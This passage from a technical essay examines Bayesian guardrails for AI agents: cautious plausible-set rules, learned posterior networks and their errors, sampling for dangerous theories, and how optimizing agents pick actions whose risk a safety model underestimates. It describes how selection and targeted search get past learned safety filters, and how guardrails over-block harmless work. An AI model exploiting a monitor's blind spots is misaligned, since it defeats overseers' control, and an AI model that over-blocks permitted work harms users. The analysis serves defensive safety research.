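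Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, their algorithm avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, and asks less and less often as the time horizon grows. The method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks for help when a situation is far from earlier ones in which it asked, and otherwise acts alone.

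A learned imitation of the mentor is not a safe substitute for the mentor. Developers often train an agent for reward while penalizing departures from a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail as a safeguard when the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of behavior. If no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies this option in bandits where a single action can do irreparable damage.

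Asking a person to review rejected actions also has a downside. Consider 100 rejected actions from the earlier example, 99 with a harm probability of 0.005 and one with 0.5, and suppose each review subtracts 0.1 from the total gain. A perfect reviewer recovers 49.5, which leaves a net gain of 39.5 after the reviews are subtracted. A reviewer who approves everything also approves the dangerous action, which loses 49 on average and leaves a net loss of 9.5. Deferral therefore makes sense only if reviewers catch enough of the rare dangerous cases.

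### Thresholds that follow the stakes

The break-even probability is the value of the action divided by the loss from the harm. For an action worth 1, it is 0.2 if the loss is 5, and 0.00001 if the loss is 100,000. A single threshold would be too strict for minor harms or too lax for catastrophes. The 2024 guardrail represents harm as one yes-or-no event, so it would need a separate event and threshold for each level of severity.

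This would reduce overcaution most for low-stakes actions. Overcaution would remain a problem where the stakes are highest, because at a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a single plausible theory that gives an action a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is enough to block it. Bengio and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgment for the designer, and their 2026 theorem does not determine the best level.

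Another way to account for the stakes is to change what the agent believes it could lose. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a Bayesian agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which considers a large negative reward, −L, possible. After consistently high rewards, the agent becomes wary of novel schemes. In a one-step example, suppose its usual behavior earns 0.9 and a new scheme would earn 1 unless it leads to −100. The scheme is worth trying only if the agent thinks the probability of −100 is below about 0.001. The caution comes from the size of the possible loss, and the agent still averages over its theories.

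### Tests on language-model agents

Tests of guardrails for language-model agents now often measure usefulness as well as safety. *StepGuard* (2026) tests different guardrails on the same agent and measures both safety and performance on harmless tasks, which isolates how much each guardrail reduces usefulness. *DreamGuard* (2026), which uses a learned model of the world to anticipate risks, reports the share of unsafe runs in which a guardrail intervenes, the share of safe runs it wrongly flags, and the time per check.

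These guardrails do not take the highest harm estimate over a posterior. The most similar to that approach is a prompted guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. The guardrail's instructions are to block a plan if any of several conditions holds, such as when the plan can expose sensitive information. This rule depends on what a plan could do rather than how likely that outcome is, so it may cause the same kind of overcaution as a very small κ.

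For long tasks, the rate of false alarms per step matters as much as the risk per step. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, independently at each step, it will interrupt 40% of harmless 25-step tasks at least once.

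## Applying the cautious rule to a learned posterior

The theorems behind the guardrail assume an exact posterior over theories, but any system that considers more than a short list of theories would have to use a learned posterior. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and ask how to correct conservatively for a network's errors. Training the network to give wide posteriors is only part of the answer, because a wide posterior can make harm look less likely.

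### When the true theory drops out

If the true theory's exact posterior is above the cutoff κ but the network's estimate is below it, the true theory can drop out of the plausible set. The highest harm probability among the remaining theories may then be too low.

If the network never underestimates the true theory's weight by more than a factor of 10, dividing the cutoff κ by 10 restores the guarantee. In the exploding bandit, this lowers the cutoff for 95% assurance from 0.00005 to 0.000005. But that bound on the error has to hold at every step, and nobody can identify which theory is the true one.

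The training loss is not very sensitive to that factor. Suppose the exact posterior gives the true theory a weight of 0.001, and the network gives it 0.000001 but has the other theories in the right proportions. This thousandfold error removes the theory from the bandit's plausible set, yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the network's is only 0.006 nats. The theory is true in only one in a thousand simulated cases with these data, so the network sees few examples that would correct the error.

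Bengio argues that more computation can bring learned estimators closer to the exact posterior, even without more real data. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) qualifies this for networks that learn Bayesian prediction from simulated datasets by splitting their error into three parts. More simulated data reduce the estimation error, but only a richer class of networks reduces the approximation error. The optimization error, which comes from imperfect training, does not necessarily fall with a larger network or longer training.

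A small average error also doesn't guarantee a small error on the data at hand. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) studies a sampler that updates groups of parameters with learned networks. The paper bounds the error each pass adds, but the bound depends on the networks' accuracy on the observed dataset, whereas training minimizes their average error over simulated ones. Even a divergence of 0.0002 nats only limits the error in any probability after one pass to 0.01, so a theory with a posterior probability of 0.005 could still end up with no weight.

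The averaging rule is less sensitive to such errors. In the earlier example with four theories, D has a posterior of 0.05 and a harm probability of 0.90. Suppose a network moves 0.04 of that weight to the harmless theory A. The average falls from 0.078 to 0.042. With κ = 0.012, the plausible-set estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.30, because D is no longer in the set. Moving 1% of the posterior changes the average by at most 0.01, but it can change the maximum by almost any amount.

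### Width and pessimism about harm

Suppose the exact posterior for a parameter θ is a standard normal distribution, and a network gets the center right but the width wrong. The table shows the probability of harm for three ways harm could depend on θ.

| Harm occurs when θ is | Too narrow, standard deviation 0.8 | Exact, 1 | Too wide, 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| above −1 | 89% | 84% | 79% |
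| between −1 and 1 | 79% | 68% | 58% |

Widening the posterior moves probability from its center to its tails. This raises the estimated risk of an action if only extreme values make the action harmful, and lowers it if the most likely values do. A network can therefore be conservative by the coverage test and still understate the risk.

At a threshold of 10%, the understatements in the table would not matter, since the guardrail would reject the action anyway. Understatement matters more when the harmful range is narrow. Suppose two satellites will collide if they pass within 10 meters of each other along one axis, and the best estimate of their separation is zero. If the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 10 meters, the probability of a collision is 68%. If the network's posterior has a standard deviation of 100 meters instead, the estimated probability is only 8%, which is below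 the threshold, so the guardrail accepts the course.

To be pessimistic about harm, an estimator must shift probability toward the harmful outcome, wherever that outcome lies. One way to do this is to weight harmful examples more heavily when training a network to predict harm. With cross-entropy and a weight of 5, the best possible network multiplies the odds of harm by 5, so it reports 21% when the true probability is 5%. For such a network, the weighting is equivalent to lowering the rejection threshold, and it does not identify which estimates are wrong.

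Taking the worst case over a credible region also means that the rule never becomes less cautious when the region grows and keeps all its old values, because the highest harm probability inside it cannot fall. In the satellite example, both posteriors have a 95% region that includes a collision, so a worst-case rule rejects the course under either one.

The same is true of the plausible set if flattening preserves the order of the theories. If we raise every theory's weight to the same power between 0 and 1 and then rescale, each theory's weight rises relative to those of more probable theories, so no theory leaves the set. Wide posteriors therefore suit a worst-case rule better than an averaging one, though a larger set also blocks more of the harmless actions.

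### What each training method protects

The effect of balancing depends on what the network predicts. In a classifier that separates harmful from harmless actions, balancing tends to pull outputs toward 0.5, which lowers confidence in predictions of harm as well as predictions of no harm.

This is a particular problem when harm is rare. Suppose half the training examples are harmful, but only 1% of the actions in use are. The classifier's odds must then be divided by 99 to give the odds of harm in use, so an output of 0.99 becomes a 50% probability of harm. If balancing softens that output to 0.95, the probability drops to 16%, and a rule that blocks actions at 20% or above would allow the action. Softening an output of 0.05 to 0.15 raises the probability only from 0.05% to 0.18%, which doesn't change the decision.

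Balancing is more promising for a posterior over theories. Under the conditions of the plausible-set theorem, the true theory's prior is above κ, and its exact posterior is also above κ with probability at least 1 − δ. When both are above κ, any estimate between them keeps the true theory in the set. But balancing does not guarantee that every estimate lies between them. Also, a network that returns the prior would make the guardrail use far too many theories.

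A coverage penalty applies to regions of parameter values, so a network can satisfy it and still underestimate the probability of harm. Suppose two independent parameters each have a standard normal posterior, and a network reports standard deviations of 0.9 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Its joint 95% region contains the true pair about 96% of the time, because the excess width for the second parameter offsets the missing width for the first. But if harm occurs when the first parameter exceeds 2, the network gives harm a probability of 1.3% instead of 2.3%.

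Coverage penalties also provide little information about very improbable theories. With batches of 128, a calibrated estimator produces a tail mass below 0.00005 in only about one batch in 160, so the penalty has almost no data at the level of the bandit's cutoff. A more direct test would simulate many actions and compare the predicted probability of harm with how often harm occurs, especially among actions the network rates as safe.

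With an ensemble, the guardrail can use the highest estimated probability of harm from any member. In the earlier example, the exact posterior is a standard normal, and two networks with a standard deviation of 0.8 center their posteriors at −0.5 and 0.5. If harm occurs above 2, their estimates are 0.1% and 3.0%. The exact probability is 2.3%, which is above the ensemble's average of 1.6% but below the higher estimate.

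Taking the highest estimate differs from the rule for a committee of theories, because each network's estimate is already an average over theories. In the committee example, five perfect networks would all output the average, so their maximum would also be 6.9%.

The guardrail could also consider individual theories, keeping any theory that at least one network gives enough weight and then taking the highest harm probability among those kept. Networks trained on the same simulations share some errors, so they can all drop the true theory together. Suppose each of five networks drops it 5% of the time. If a shared error causes half of each network's failures, the combined set misses the true theory at least 2.5% of the time, compared with about three times in ten million if the failures were independent.

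### Searching for cautious theories

Samples from even an accurate posterior network may not include the theory that matters. If a theory has 1% of the posterior probability, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, so it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. With new samples at each step of a 25-step episode, it takes about 620 samples per step to have a 95% chance of drawing the theory at every step.

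The number of samples needed is roughly three divided by the theory's weight. At the bandit's cutoff of 0.00005, that is about 60,000 samples, or 600,000 if the network understates the theory's weight tenfold. Sampling is infeasible in the example with a 100-bit theory, where the cutoff of 4 × 10⁻³² would require about 8 × 10³¹ samples.

Experiments on physical control run into similar limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) decides whether an action is safe by testing samples from a posterior over how the system moves. A guarantee of 0.9999 per step required an impractical number of samples. The experiments used up to 5,000, which gave a guarantee of about 0.999 with 99% confidence. If all the samples have to be safe, reaching 0.9999 would take about 46,000.

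Flattening the posterior before sampling can make improbable theories appear more often. Suppose one theory has a weight of 99% and another 1%. Taking the square root of both weights and rescaling raises the second to 9%, so 32 samples are enough for about a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. When there are many theories, flattening can instead make the one we want less likely to be drawn. If one theory has 98%, the theory we want has 1%, and a million others share the remaining 1% equally, nearly all the samples after flattening come from the million, and the chance that a given sample is the theory we want falls from 1% to 0.1%.

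Bengio and colleagues instead suggest searching at a low temperature, or one that falls gradually. A tempered sampler draws each theory with probability proportional to its score raised to the power 1/T. The lower the temperature T, the more often it draws the theory with the highest score. If the score is posterior times harm probability, as in the product rule, the sampler tends to draw theories that are plausible and assign a high probability to harm.

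In the example with four theories, sampling from the posterior draws D 5% of the time, so a 95% chance of finding it takes 59 samples. Using the product as the score raises D's share to 58% at T = 1, where four samples are enough, and to 84% at T = 0.25, where two are enough.

However, the score has to match the rule. In the earlier example where the product rule picks a false theory, the sampler draws the true theory 27% of the time at T = 1 but only 2% at T = 0.25. A search of the plausible set should instead look for the highest harm probability among theories above the cutoff.

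Running a new search for every action could take too long. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a network to do the sampling, so that most of the computation happens before deployment. This adds another learned component, which may fail to find a dangerous theory even if the posterior network gives it the right weight.

A search that finds a theory predicting harm is stronger evidence than a search that finds none. If it finds one, the guardrail can check how well that theory explains the data and compare it with the others it has found. Missing some of the more probable theories makes the running total too small, which errs toward keeping the theory that predicts harm. If the search finds none, it may have missed a theory in the set that predicts harm, which would make the maximum too low and the guardrail less cautious than it should be.

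### Choosing among many actions

An agent that compares many actions tends to choose ones whose risk the network underestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. If we pick the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

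Suppose every available action has a 5% probability of harm, and the guardrail's threshold is 1%. The network's errors are independent and normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 3. Each action then has an 8% chance of passing. If the agent tries 20 actions, the chance that at least one passes is 82%, and if it tries 100, the chance is more than 99.9%.

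The probability also depends on the agent's objective. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study systems that sample N candidates, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and return the one with the highest predicted reward. If 1% of candidates are unsafe ones that pass the filter and outscore every safe candidate, the system returns an unsafe candidate with a probability of at least 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. They prove that this can happen even when the average errors of the safety and reward models are arbitrarily small.

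Average coverage over all actions therefore does not reflect coverage on the actions an agent selects, especially when the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous, as in the exploding bandit.

An exact posterior avoids this problem on average over the prior. If it gives an action a 5% chance of harm given all the data, that probability still holds when an agent uses the same data to choose the action. *LiSA* (2026), a method for adapting safety policies over time, relies on this property. It admits a rule only if a low percentile of the exact posterior for the rule's reliability is above a set level. With 28 cases in favor and none against, the 5th percentile is 0.90, and the guarantee still holds if those counts are used to choose among rules. A learned posterior, however, does not account for the network's own error, so selection can favor actions that the network wrongly rates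 as safe.

A safety margin has to allow for how an agent selects its actions. In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues propose a margin based on the network's approximation error. If the error is at most 0.02, for example, requiring an estimate below 0.03 keeps the exact posterior probability below 0.05. But this error limit holds only for most queries, and an agent may seek out the exceptions. They define "most" by the queries that the system will receive in use, which could include those an agent chooses. However, they assume the network converges on those queries, while an agent that searches for approved actions changes the queries as the network changes.

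With the errors in the example above, a 95% chance of catching one action with a true risk of 1% requires lowering the threshold by a factor of about 7. The same chance of catching all of 100 such actions requires a factor of about 44, and for 10,000 actions the factor is 160. These figures assume independent normal errors, and a search that targets the network's weak points could do more damage. Thresholds this low would also block many useful actions.

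The agent can also limit how strongly it selects for high scores. If 1% of the approved actions are unsafe and the agent picks at random from the higher-scoring half, the chance of an unsafe choice is at most 2%, no matter how many candidates there are. Wachi and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for agents that stay close to the original distribution of approved actions. Their method reduces how much selection amplifies the filter's mistakes but cannot remove those mistakes.

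Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy known to be safe. They warn that picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe tends to select one whose risk has been underestimated, and that ordinary conformal guarantees for a fixed policy no longer hold when they are used to choose a policy. Their method limits how much more often the new policy can take an action than the safe policy does. It tests limits from cautious to ambitious and requires every limit tested so far to meet the risk target. This controls the expected rate of violations with a finite amount of data, but the new policy can't take any action that the safe policy never takes.

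*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that with high probability all decisions in a set are safe at once. An agent could then choose freely within the set. An empty set would satisfy this guarantee, so the difficulty is making the set large enough to be useful. The exact plausible-set bound also covers all actions at once, which is why it matters so much if the plausible set excludes the true theory.

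### Tests of the combination

Some work from 2025 and 2026 connects approximate posteriors to safety constraints. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) chooses experiments and decisions using an approximate posterior, and can require critical conditions to hold with a set posterior probability. The paper notes that checking the conditions only at the posterior mean does not control the probability of violating them. The probability requirement depends on how much of the posterior predicts a violation, so it can still be met when a correct but improbable theory predicts one.

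*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) develops similar guarantees for physical systems, where a controller must keep the system in a safe region with a given posterior probability. It also describes earlier controllers that enforce safety for every model in a credible set, which is closer to the plausible-set rule. These methods depend on the structure of a particular physical system and do not address a long list of unrelated theories.

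No published experiment appears to have combined a conservatively trained posterior network with the plausible-set rule. The exploding bandit experiment used exact posteriors, while Laplante and colleagues measured the coverage and calibration of their networks, not harm. Bengio and colleagues leave tests of epistemic caution in their 2026 design to future work. The bandit would be a good first test because its 1,024 theories are few enough to compute the exact posterior at every step. Researchers could train networks on different numbers of simulated episodes and count how often the true theory drops out of the plausible set, first when actions are random and then when a reward-seeking agent chooses them.
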